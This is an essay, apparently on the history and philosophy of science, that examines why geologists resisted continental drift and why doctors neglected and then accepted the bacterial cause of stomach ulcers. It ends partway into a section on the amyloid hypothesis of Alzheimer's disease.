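The contradiction was weaker than it looked. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, point out that the success of Pratt's model did not show that Airy's would have failed, and that both gave good results. The gravity data were strong evidence that the crust floats, but did little to show which model correctly described how. Hayford and Bowie had excellent reasons to calculate with Pratt's model, but their colleagues had much weaker reasons to treat it as a description of the crust and reject continental drift because of it.

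Oreskes thinks that two principles of method also counted against drift. One was "multiple working hypotheses", which the Chicago geologist T. C. Chamberlin had named and promoted. Many American geologists believed that they should keep several explanations in mind and weigh each against what they observed. Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. Oreskes connects this objection to politics, arguing that Americans thought science, like democracy, should be pluralistic and found Wegener's sweeping theory autocratic.

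The other principle, uniformitarianism, was that geologists should explain the past by what they can observe today. For example, they inferred ancient climates from fossil animals by assuming that tropical animals had lived in the tropics. If the continents had once been arranged differently, ocean currents and climates would have been different too, and that inference would have been unsafe. Many geologists also felt that this principle separated their science from the Book of Genesis, so they were reluctant to weaken it.

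The matching fossils still needed an explanation. In the early 1930s Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had connected the continents from time to time and later subsided. American geologists widely accepted this idea, though Oreskes notes that the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

That acceptance is hard to reconcile with the view that Americans rejected drift out of loyalty to strict standards. Chamberlin's son Rollin, also a geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections to drift in 1926. Fano and Macchia report that the philosopher Ronald Giere thought Rollin was more interested in defending his father's theory of how the earth formed than in following his father's method. A geologist who followed the method would have kept drift on the list of hypotheses, however sceptical he was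 about it.

### How geologists elsewhere judged it

If American standards were the reason for resistance to drift, geologists with other standards should have been more receptive to it. Many were, but *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (1985) shows that responses varied by country. Swiss geologists accepted drift quickly, despite strong anti-German feeling during and after the First World War, because it helped to explain the Alps. Dutch geologists working in Indonesia were just as enthusiastic, and the Spanish were receptive. German opinion ranged from angry rejection to active support. Most French, Belgian and Italian geologists opposed drift. The Belgians thought the present arrangement of the continents was too beautifully symmetrical to have come from the break-up of a single landmass.

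French and Belgian geologists rejected drift without sharing American standards, so Oreskes's explanation cannot cover every country. The evidence alone does not explain the differences between countries either, since geologists everywhere had access to much the same publications. The war, language, academic authority and personal rivalries all affected how they read those publications.

The geologists who most favoured drift tended to work where it was most useful. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit, one of its strongest supporters, lived among rocks that closely matched those of South America and showed traces of ancient ice sheets. He published a detailed comparison of the two continents in 1927 and a general defence of drift, *Our Wandering Continents*, ten years later. People are usually more impressed by rocks they have studied than by rocks they have read about, so geologists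 in different places did not have quite the same evidence. But local rocks can't fully explain their disagreement, because American geologists had the folded Appalachians, which posed the same problem for the shrinking-earth theory as the Alps did.

Historians usually say that American opinion turned against continental drift at the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' 1926 symposium in New York. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues instead that Americans had already discussed drift at length, and that the meeting mattered much less than a 1928 volume presented as a collection of its papers. In his view, a few powerful geologists who would not listen to foreigners then defeated the theory, and the articles by Willis and Schuchert completed its defeat.

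If Newman is right, closure was an important reason for the rejection of drift. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, adds that leading textbook authors, including Schuchert, helped to keep drift from being taken seriously. Textbooks would have been an effective way to pass the dominant hypothesis on to students. Krill's account needs careful reading, though, because he began his research believing that the rejection was a scandal and went looking for a cover-up, which he says he found.

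Foreign ideas about drift did reach American geologists, however, and at least one prominent insider supported them. Wegener's book came out in English in 1924, and the Smithsonian Institution published a French geologist's article about drift the next year. The Carnegie Institution of Washington published du Toit's comparison of Africa and South America. Daly, a professor at Harvard, argued for drift and urged his colleagues to take it up. The problem was that few other American geologists thought these ideas worth working on.

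### Whether drift deserved more work

Šešelja and Weber (2012), in *Rationality and irrationality in the history of continental drift*, examine that question using the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. They conclude that Wegener's theory, with or without Holmes's model, was worth pursuing despite the objections, although the evidence did not yet justify accepting it.

Fano and Macchia try to calculate how likely continental drift was, given the evidence available in the early 1930s. They start by giving it a probability of only 5 per cent, because it was so speculative and went against geologists' habits of thought. Then they estimate how likely each piece of evidence would have been if continents drift and if they don't.

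| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Dividing the first number in each row by the second shows how strongly that evidence favours drift. Multiplying the results by the starting odds of 5 to 95 gives

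$$\frac{5}{95} \times 9 \times 9 \times 9 \times \frac{9}{4} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{4}{9} = \frac{81}{19}$$

These odds correspond to a probability of 81 per cent. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift was not rational, and that pursuing it was at least rational.

They also say small changes to the starting estimates would make little difference, but the result depends heavily on the three values of 0.1. Those values imply that opponents of drift had almost no explanation for the climates, fossils and rocks, whereas many geologists thought land connections explained the fossils quite well. If each 0.1 becomes 0.3, the probability of drift falls to about 14 per cent. The calculation also treats the pieces of evidence as nearly independent, although misidentifying ancient plants, for example, could affect both the fossil and climate records.

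Still, 14 per cent would be a good reason to investigate drift, so in this sense the more cautious numbers support Šešelja and Weber. A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought that Wegener was probably wrong and that a few colleagues should investigate drift anyway.

American geologists could usefully have done more to compare rocks on opposite sides of an ocean, as du Toit had shown how to do. They could also have done more work on gravity, like that of the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz, who in 1927 published measurements he had made on a submarine and in 1934 wrote about how gravity bore on the idea of currents in the mantle.

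### Magnetism, the sea floor and the navy

The evidence that revived drift came from people who had mostly been studying other subjects. In the 1950s two British groups of geophysicists, led by P. M. S. Blackett in London and by S. K. Runcorn at Cambridge and later Newcastle, measured the magnetism of old rocks to learn about the earth's magnetic field. Some rocks record the direction of the field when they form. The field is roughly horizontal near the equator and nearly vertical near the poles, so the angle a rock records shows how far it was from the pole when it formed.

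Both groups found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Either the continents or the poles could have moved, and at first most geophysicists favored the explanation that the poles had. But if only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should have pointed to the same pole. By the late 1950s results from India and Australia indicated that the continents had moved as well.

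The American geologist Harry Hess then revived the idea of currents in the mantle. In a report to the US Office of Naval Research in 1960 and a paper in 1962, he proposed that new crust forms at long mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it, and sinks again at deep trenches. This removed one of the main physical objections to Wegener, because continents no longer had to plough through the ocean floor.

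It also led to a decisive test. Geophysicists had discovered that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle would point south. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, realised independently that a spreading sea floor would record these reversals. Molten rock at a ridge is magnetised in the direction of the earth's field as it hardens, and then moves away on both sides. The ocean floor should therefore have parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, with the stripes on one side of the ridge mirroring those on the other. If the floor spreads at 2 centimetres a year on each side, a million years between reversals will produce a stripe 20 kilometres wide. Such a pattern would be very surprising if the sea floor did not spread, so the test had high evidential power. By 1966 British and American scientists had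 confirmed the prediction, and within two years others had combined drift and sea-floor spreading into the theory of plate tectonics.

They could do this so quickly because much of the data already existed. The Office of Naval Research had been paying for sea-floor surveys for military reasons since the Second World War. In the 1960s a network of earthquake detectors, set up to monitor a treaty restricting nuclear tests, supplied more data. None of this money depended on whether geologists liked continental drift, and it helped to settle the question largely by accident.

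Pellegrini doubts that evidence explains why geologists came to accept continental drift. He notes that several eminent scientists still opposed drift at a Royal Society meeting in 1964, and that one author published seventy-four objections to it as late as 1972. He also cites a survey of American geologists, in which 22 per cent had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 per cent by 1977. According to him, recent converts and firm opponents were equally unfamiliar with the new research. He sees the dispute as part of a much older conflict between "fixism", a style of thought that expects things to stay as they are, and "mobilism", which expects them to change. In his view, mobilists won because they gained university posts and taught the next generation.

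His account explains the stubborn opponents better than it explains the timing. Biologists had accepted mobilism, in the form of the theory of evolution, decades before geologists accepted drift. The survey also found that the geologists who knew the new research best had accepted drift before 1970. The others may have trusted them, which is sensible for anyone who hasn't read the papers. *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022), Pellegrini's reply to his critics, describes the recent converts and the opponents as equally well versed in the research, the opposite of what he had written before. Either way, the two groups did not differ in how well they knew the research, so part of the shift toward drift was probably social. But evidence may still have persuaded the specialists whom the rest followed.

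### Evidence, money, careers and insularity

Evidence was important both to the rejection of drift and to its revival. The evidence available in the 1920s was too weak to require belief, and better evidence later persuaded many American insiders within a few years. But weak evidence doesn't explain why so few Americans worked on drift in the meantime. A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain it either, because no major funder turned against the idea, as far as the record shows. Money probably mattered more to how long the dispute lasted, since settling it took large surveys of the ocean floor.

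The evidence about careers is suggestive but limited. Wegener spent years trying to get a professorship in Germany, and a friend quoted by the United States Geological Survey said that universities turned him down because his interests crossed the boundaries between subjects. This is a sign of closed disciplines, though it has little to do with drift in particular. Pellegrini cites studies showing that scientists who had published more were less likely to accept drift, and that those who accepted it in the late 1960s were mainly young. Older scientists may have had more to lose by changing their minds, but these findings are weak evidence of what a young American geologist would have risked in 1930.

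The remaining explanation is insularity, and the strongest evidence is for cohesion. American geologists had learned the same methods and relied on the same model of the crust, so most of them had the same objections. Closure contributed too, if Newman is right about the power of a few leading figures. Geology as a whole never locked onto the idea of fixed continents, because the Swiss, the Dutch, du Toit, Holmes and others continued to take drift seriously, but American geology came much closer to doing so.

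It is open to dispute whether shared standards should count as insularity, and there is a strong case that they were a reasonable way to read evidence. Scientists have to judge a new theory by something, and the American standards had served geology well. Pratt's model made accurate predictions, and uniformitarianism had helped geologists explain the earth's history without miracles. It would have been reckless to give up both for a theory that had not explained what forces moved the continents. *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021), a Dutch paper on the case, argues that the disagreement before 1930 and the rapid agreement after 1960 were both rational, which would mean that the Americans were being careful.

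One argument for calling American geologists insular is that people who share an assumption rarely question it. Hardly any of them had a professional reason to ask whether Airy's model would have fitted the gravity data just as well. They also applied their standards unevenly, criticising Wegener for building too much on too little evidence but then accepting strips of land for which they had no independent evidence. Oreskes says they loosened or gave up these standards between the 1920s and the 1960s. If they did so only because the new evidence forced them to, the standards had been protecting the dominant hypothesis from milder challenges.

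American geologists' standards gave them fair reasons to doubt that continents move, but one of those standards, the method of multiple working hypotheses, required them to keep working on the idea.

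## Bacteria and stomach ulcers

The history of the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers has two episodes that need separate explanations. By the 1950s, doctors had stopped working on the idea. From 1983, they had to judge a new version of it from the Australians Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who had evidence that earlier doctors lacked. People often combine these episodes into a single story, in which specialists ruled out bacteria because of one bad study and then shunned Warren and Marshall, who proved them wrong.

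A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. According to PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #4*, about 10 per cent of people in developed countries had ulcers at the disease's peak in the twentieth century, and surgeons removed part or all of the stomach in about a tenth of those cases.

### Palmer's study

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American specialist in digestive diseases, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. About a fifth of these people were healthy and the rest had digestive complaints. In the usual account, his study convinced doctors that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, and so ended research on bacteria and ulcers for a generation. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces this account mainly to the writings of Warren and Marshall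 themselves. Philosophers have since repeated it, including Kevin Zollman, who used it to argue that scientists can share results too freely.

Palmer's result was wrong, because the bacterium is so common that hundreds of his subjects must have carried it. The most likely reason is the stain he used. Šešelja and Straßer point out in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2014) that he used haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that show tissue structure very well but spiral bacteria poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which deposits grains of silver on the bacteria and makes them look larger and darker.

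The bacteria can be faintly visible in tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin. Warren first noticed them in 1979 as a thin blue line on a sample stained with these dyes, according to a teaching case from NSTA, the American association of science teachers. He increased the magnification, thought he saw bacteria, and ordered a silver stain to see them better. Doctors had taken the sample from a man with a badly inflamed stomach, using a flexible endoscope. This type of viewing tube came into use after Palmer's study and gave pathologists much better stomach tissue than they were used to.

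But Palmer had some warning. Doctors already used silver stains to find the spiral bacteria that cause syphilis. In 1940 two Boston researchers, Freedberg and Barron, found spiral bacteria in stomach tissue from surgical patients and pointed out that haematoxylin and eosin were unsuitable for detecting them. Palmer cited their paper. If many researchers had still been interested in bacteria, one of them should have noticed the problem with his method, but Radomski and colleagues suspected that by 1954 hardly any still were.

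### What doctors were writing before 1954

To find out, Radomski and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcer published from 1943 to 1953. They found 184 papers and were able to analyse 162. They used a program to find every word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochaetes are spiral bacteria), and read each passage to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

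Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Three of the four just listed bacteria among many other possibilities. Barber and Franklin, who published the fourth in 1946, took the idea seriously and looked for bacteria in patients' stomachs during operations.

That contrast is a little unfair, because the researchers read the passages on bacteria for their meaning but only counted the appearances of "acid". A paper can mention stomach acid without blaming it for ulcers. The low number for bacteria is still striking on its own, and a broader search of PubMed supports it:

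| Papers that mention peptic ulcer | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,579 | 3,251 |
| Also mention bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Also mention acid | 71 | 136 |
| Also mention vagotomy, an operation to reduce acid | 234 | 205 |

Papers that mentioned bacteria made up 0.4 per cent of the total both before and after Palmer's study. If the study had ended an active line of research, that share should have fallen. Most of the first ten of these papers were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers, and some dealt with infections that followed a burst ulcer.

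These searches leave out everything in other languages, and 132 of the 184 papers came from the United States. Software assigned the subject labels to 80 of the 186 original search results without human checking, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. PubMed holds few papers from the early 1940s, and because the search starts in 1943, it can't show when the decline began or how popular the hypothesis was at its peak. Published papers also don't show which projects never started. Radomski and colleagues suggest looking at grant applications, which might show whether anyone asked for money to study bacteria and didn't get it.

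### Why interest had faded

Researchers saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but they couldn't tell which kind, if any, caused the disease. In the early twentieth century a researcher named Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses, and he recommended surgery to remove the original infection. Other researchers could not repeat his experiments either. Doctors also realised that removing every such infection was dangerous and practically impossible, and that people could have one and be healthy. By 1940 his theory was in disrepute.

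Rosenow's failure was evidence against streptococci from the mouth as a cause of ulcers, but it provided little evidence about other bacteria living in the stomach. Researchers kept finding bacteria there, but mostly assumed that the bacteria had arrived by accident or had settled in an existing ulcer.

There was much better evidence for acid. Karl Schwarz had coined the slogan "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910, and the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers. In 1943 Dragstedt and a colleague introduced vagotomy, cutting the vagus nerve to reduce the stomach's acid output. The operation worked and remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

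Other doctors thought ulcers had psychological causes. In 1934 Franz Alexander proposed that suppressed desires, such as a desire to be fed, could lead to ulcers, and British doctors soon began looking for an "ulcer type" of person. During the Second World War ulcers became far more common among soldiers, which seemed to confirm that stress caused them. But on the Eastern Front, men in the supply lines suffered more from ulcers than the men doing the fighting. Radomski and colleagues quote George Davey Smith, who argues that the belief that stress caused ulcers kept people from building on the bacterial theory.

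By then many specialists thought that several causes worked together. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell proposed that an ulcer forms when a ratio like this one becomes too large:

$$\frac{\text{personality} + \text{emotional strain} + \text{heredity} + \dots}{\text{resistance to ulcers}}$$

They could easily have added infection to the top line but did not mention bacteria. Doctors had good evidence that acid mattered but little evidence to rule out infection.

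### Whether bacteria still deserved work

Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study. Šešelja and Weber made the same form of argument about continental drift, and Šešelja also worked on the text analysis, so these assessments are not independent.

They argue, first, that the objections to a bacterial cause had answers. Palmer's method had a known weakness. Doctors doubted that bacteria could survive in stomach acid, but researchers had reported in the 1920s that some kinds resist acid better than others. The success of acid-reducing treatments did not rule out infection, since bacteria might damage the lining and expose it to acid.

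Second, researchers had plenty of experiments to try. They could have repeated Palmer's study with a silver stain, or given antibiotics to patients with ulcers. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague in Belgium found that an antibiotic changed the amounts of urea and ammonia in stomach juice, a sign that bacteria were breaking down the urea.

On Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of alternative medicine, the physician Kimball Atwood gives reasons to think this work would have achieved little. He says that doctors had no simple and safe way to take stomach samples from living patients until flexible endoscopes became widely available in the late 1970s. Bacteriologists also had to learn how to grow unusually demanding organisms such as *H. pylori*, which grows slowly and does best in air with only about 5 per cent oxygen. Doctors who couldn't grow it would have had to guess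 which antibiotics to use, and curing the infection turned out to take several drugs at once.

Atwood himself describes a doctor, John Lykoudis, who may have guessed right. In 1958 Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, concluded that ulcers were an infection, and by trial and error he developed a pill containing three antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results, although his surviving notes don't record how each patient did. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he proposed to the Greek health minister a trial in which 50 patients would take his pill and 50 would have conventional treatment. He wrote that he could understand why the authorities would not approve his treatment, but not why they would not test it. They turned down the trial, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee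 fined him.

Atwood thinks Lykoudis suffered an injustice, but stresses that Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria he blamed. He would have looked to the authorities much like a quack with devoted patients. His story comes mainly from sympathetic biographers.

Still, Lykoudis was asking others to pursue his hypothesis, not to accept it, and his proposed trial would have been cheap. Atwood's points about technology explain why nobody could have established the bacterial hypothesis in the 1950s, but not why nobody repeated Palmer's study with a better stain, since Palmer had collected samples from more than a thousand people without a flexible endoscope. If Šešelja and Straßer are right, English-language research on ulcers was locked onto acid as its main working hypothesis.

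### Why so few doctors tried

The evidence explains a good part of the neglect of bacteria. Two bacterial theories had failed, and vagotomy gave researchers a sensible reason to work on acid. That justifies doing only a little research on bacteria, but Radomski and colleagues found almost no such research.

Nobody has shown that money was the reason, or examined the grant records that might settle the matter. The companies that later made fortunes from acid-reducing drugs can't have been responsible, because those drugs only arrived in the 1970s. There is also little evidence that career pressure was the reason. According to one later account, Freedberg dropped the subject after his chief told him to stick to cardiology, but a single anecdote can't explain the behaviour of a whole speciality.

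Palmer's study used to be the best evidence that cohesion locked the field onto its dominant hypothesis, because it seemed to show a close community adopting one man's mistake. The text analysis undermines that interpretation. Šešelja and Straßer even suggest that information spread too little, since doctors overlooked the published warning about the dyes.

Lykoudis is a better example of closure. He was an outsider who funded his own work, reported good results and couldn't get a hearing. But like Pons and Fleischmann with cold fusion, he lacked a result that others could check. He also started after research on bacteria had faded, so his rejection can't explain the decline. Marshall later edited a book of first-hand accounts that also includes Chinese doctors who say they found in 1972 that antibiotics cure ulcers. Perhaps doctors outside the English-speaking world were more willing to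 try antibiotics, but Marshall chose these accounts after the doctors had turned out to be right.

### From the first letters to the eradication trials

The second episode began in 1979, when Warren discovered the bacteria at the Royal Perth Hospital. The philosopher Paul Thagard has reconstructed the episode in two papers. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), the hospital's head of gastroenterology suggested in 1981 that Marshall, then a trainee in internal medicine, help Warren investigate the bacteria.

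Between April and June 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren collected stomach samples from 100 patients who were already due for an endoscopy. Separate departments recorded the symptoms, the endoscopy findings and the bacteria, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. For weeks the laboratory could not grow the bacteria, because staff threw the culture dishes away after two days. Then they left one set in the incubator over the Easter weekend, and colonies appeared after five days.

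All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium, but so did about two thirds of the whole group, including many people without ulcers. The bacterium might have caused the ulcers or might just have been common.

In January 1983 Marshall submitted these results to the Australian Gastroenterological Society for its annual meeting. The society accepted 59 of 67 submissions and rejected his. Later that year *The Lancet* published two letters under a shared title, one from Warren and one from Marshall. Marshall also spoke at a workshop in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a group of bacteria that the new one resembled. Several microbiologists went home and looked for the new bacterium in their own patients. The full 1982 study appeared in *The Lancet* in 1984, after negative reports from referees. In it Marshall and Warren said they believed the bacterium was probably a cause of ulcers, but that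 a study of this kind could not prove it.

To prove a cause, they had to show what happened when someone acquired the infection or got rid of it. Marshall tested the first by infecting himself. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation, which awards medical prizes, a technician scraped two dishes of bacteria into beef broth and Marshall drank it. An earlier check had found no bacteria in his stomach. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, reports that after a week Marshall had headaches, vomiting and foul breath, and that after ten days the bacteria were established in his stomach. He began taking an antibiotic on the fourteenth day and felt well within 24 hours.

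People often overestimate what Marshall's famous experiment on himself showed. He was the only subject, and he knew what he had swallowed. The experiment supported the claim that the bacterium causes gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but Marshall ended it before he could have developed an ulcer.

The more important test was a trial that began in April 1985. Over more than two years, Marshall and his colleagues enrolled 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to take either cimetidine, which reduces acid, or a bismuth compound, which inhibits the bacterium. Each patient also took either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors managing them knew the laboratory findings. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best by far, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. Tinidazole without bismuth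 failed because the bacteria quickly became resistant to it.

In 1988, Marshall and his colleagues reported that after ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of those who still did. The difference is large, but the researchers had randomly assigned only the drugs, so patients who cleared the infection may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, more of them may have taken bismuth, which might help ulcers to heal by some means other than killing bacteria. Sceptics therefore had good reason to wait for other trials, especially to see whether ulcers stayed away once the infection had gone.

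Several groups published such trials over the next few years. In February 1994 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel to weigh the evidence. The panel's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) recommended antibiotics, along with acid-reducing drugs, for every infected patient with an ulcer, even at the first attack. The main reason was that eliminating the infection cut the risk of the ulcer returning within a year to under 10 per cent.

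The panel was more cautious about causes. It noted that researchers had no animal model of the disease and that most infected people never develop an ulcer, so other factors must also matter. It called the infection an important contributor and advised against treating infected people who had no ulcer. Like the chemists who used atoms without believing they existed, the panel could recommend a course of action before everyone agreed on the explanation.

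### Whether ten years was slow

The consensus statement came eleven years after the *Lancet* letters but only about six years after the first large trial. Thagard calls the mid-1980s evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers meagre. Conference talks that pressed the idea without careful experiments annoyed even gastroenterologists who found it interesting.

Those experiments were hard to do quickly, partly because the early treatments often failed to clear the infection. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group is roughly proportional to

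$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each group whose ulcers return. Suppose ulcers return within a year in 80 per cent of patients who stay infected and 10 per cent of those who don't. If a treatment always clears the infection, the trial compares 80 per cent with 10 per cent and can be very small. If it works in only a quarter of patients, ulcers will return in 62.5 per cent of the treated group, and the trial will need about 25 times as many patients. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers had to find better drug combinations before they could get clear answers.

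A trial that tests whether ulcers return also has to follow patients for about a year after treatment, and other groups then have to repeat it. More money and help might have saved a few years, but doctors probably could not have reached a well-founded consensus much before 1990.

Researchers began studying the idea much sooner than they accepted it. By 1989 they had published well over 100 papers on the bacterium's role in ulcers and gastritis, compared with a handful on bacteria in the decade before Palmer. Thagard also reports that some researchers set out to refute Marshall and ended up confirming his results. A field locked onto its hypothesis would not have done this much work on a rival.

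The delay is harder to defend for patients whose ulcers kept coming back. NIH described the side effects of a two-week course of antibiotics as generally minor. Once the 1988 results were out, a doctor could reasonably have offered these patients the treatment without being sure it would work.

### Whether gastroenterologists shut Marshall out

The American television programme Good Morning America tells the popular version, in which Marshall met stiff resistance from gastroenterologists around the world. It also quotes one of the sceptics, Walter Peterson, who says Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

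The popular version has some support. Many gastroenterologists called the hypothesis preposterous, and Marshall's paper was one of only eight that the Australian society rejected. But a single rejection of a trainee's early results doesn't show much, and *The Lancet*, one of the most widely read medical journals, published his work three times between 1983 and 1988. A senior gastroenterologist had put him on the project, and other gastroenterologists in Perth helped run his trial. Peterson later co-wrote a chapter for Marshall's book.

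Atwood rejects the idea that stubbornness or jealousy delayed the discovery, though he grants that individual scientists have these faults. He says that doctors had evidence that acid caused ulcers, because drugs that neutralised or suppressed it healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The ulcers usually returned when patients stopped treatment and healed again when they resumed it. He also lists several diseases that researchers traced to microbes in the same period, including Legionnaires' disease and AIDS, which suggests that medicine had no general prejudice against infectious causes.

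He is convincing about the evidence but overstates his case about the people judging it. High healing rates show that reducing acid helps, but frequent relapses were a reason to suspect that something else was involved. Thagard found that microbiologists were much more receptive to the hypothesis than gastroenterologists, although both groups could read the same papers. Gastroenterologists had existing beliefs about acid, while microbiologists were used to bacteria causing disease. So training made some difference to how doctors judged the claim.

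### The makers of acid-reducing drugs

Another suspicion is that drug companies delayed acceptance of the bacterial explanation to protect their sales. They had a motive, because cimetidine and similar drugs healed ulcers without curing the disease, so many patients kept taking them. A patient might take these drugs for ten years, compared with two weeks for antibiotics. Companies also had little reason to pay for trials of older antibiotics that they could not sell at a high price.

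Showing that this motive caused the delay would require evidence that companies discouraged research on the bacterium, or that trials started late for lack of funding. Given the number of papers, active suppression probably had little effect. The companies' interests also differed. A firm that sold bismuth stood to gain from the new theory, and makers of acid-reducing drugs stood to gain to some extent, because some of the new treatments included these drugs. NIH described one such treatment, the powerful acid-reducing drug omeprazole with a single antibiotic, which cleared the infection in more than 80 per cent of patients in some studies.

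Drug company money may have kept many specialists busy comparing one acid-reducing drug with another, without anyone intending to hold back the bacterial hypothesis. This is more plausible than deliberate suppression. It might have caused some delay after 1983, but nobody has measured how much.

The evidence was therefore the most important cause of the delay after 1983, since doctors' opinions broadly followed the trials. Career incentives did not stop Marshall, who was still a trainee when he began, and by 1996 he was booked for talks 18 months ahead. They may have discouraged others, but there is no record of it. Gastroenterology was somewhat closed to the new idea, and gastroenterologists' shared training made them slower to see its promise. This did limited harm because Marshall could go around them. Before the Brussels workshop, he had posted samples of the bacterium to a microbiologist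 in England, who could examine it without consulting a gastroenterologist.

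## The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

A theory of Alzheimer's disease takes much longer to test than the bacterial theory of ulcers, which doctors could test by clearing the infection and waiting a year to see whether the ulcer came back. Alzheimer's damage builds up over decades in an organ that doctors rarely sample, and for most of the amyloid hypothesis's history no drug could clear the suspected cause, beta-amyloid, from the brain. After more than thirty years of argument, researchers still disagree about whether the field made a mistake.

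### From a protein fragment to dementia

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the brain of a woman who had died with dementia. It had sticky plaques between the nerve cells and tangled fibres inside many of them. The tangles turned out to consist of the protein tau. In 1984 researchers identified the main ingredient of the plaques as beta-amyloid, a short piece of a larger protein called APP.

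The enzymes beta-secretase and gamma-secretase produce amyloid-beta by cutting it out of a longer protein, the amyloid precursor protein (APP). Most of the resulting pieces are 40 amino acids long, but some are 42, and the longer ones stick together more easily. They first form small floating clusters called oligomers, then fibres and plaques.

In a two-page article in *Science*, Hardy and Higgins (1992), in *Alzheimer's disease*, proposed what they called the amyloid cascade hypothesis. In outline, it has four steps:

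1. Beta-amyloid builds up in the brain.
2. The build-up changes tau, which forms tangles inside nerve cells.
3. The cells lose their connections and die.
4. Enough of this loss produces dementia.

Hardy and Allsop's *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease* gave much the same sequence. They accepted that the disease might have many causes but expected every case to pass through these steps. Ten years later, Hardy and Selkoe attributed the rest of the disease to an imbalance between how much beta-amyloid the brain makes and how much it clears.

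The amyloid hypothesis is broader than its critics sometimes suggest. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026), an opinion paper that blames institutions for the failed trials, quotes Hardy and Higgins as saying that amyloid can build up in response to injury. Guth thinks the field ignored this "escape hatch". But under the hypothesis, the amyloid then does damage of its own, so it would still be worth removing even if a head injury or an infection started the disease.

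Genetics made the hypothesis attractive. Plaques found at autopsy could be a cause or an effect of the disease, but an inherited mutation comes before the disease and can't be an effect of it. In 1991 geneticists found a mutation in the APP gene in families whose members developed Alzheimer's in middle age. Others then found mutations in two presenilin genes, which encode part of the enzyme gamma-secretase. Most of these mutations raise either the amount of beta-amyloid or the share of its longer, stickier form.

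People with Down syndrome provide similar evidence. They have three copies of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, and most have plaques by about age forty. A few families have an extra copy of APP without the rest of the chromosome, and they also develop Alzheimer's early, so the extra APP seems to be enough to cause the disease early.

In 2012 the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics reported a rare variant of APP that beta-secretase cuts less efficiently. In cell experiments, the variant lowered beta-amyloid production by about 40 per cent. It was several times more common in very old people without Alzheimer's than in patients. This was especially good evidence for the hypothesis because it concerned the ordinary disease of old age, not just the rare inherited form.

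*Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* notes that the inherited form accounts for less than 5 per cent of cases. To extend the hypothesis further, researchers had to assume that the same process causes the disease in people without the mutations. Presenilins also cut many proteins besides APP, so a presenilin mutation could harm the brain in other ways. In the early 1990s, though, no rival hypothesis had evidence of this quality.

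### Plaques without dementia

Many old people die with a lot of amyloid in their brains and no sign of dementia. Guth cites a 2013 study in the journal *Brain* that found as much amyloid and tau in a third of people without dementia as in diagnosed patients. Even among patients, tangles and nerve cell loss match the symptoms more closely than plaques do. Critics concluded that plaques might mark the death of nerve cells without causing it.

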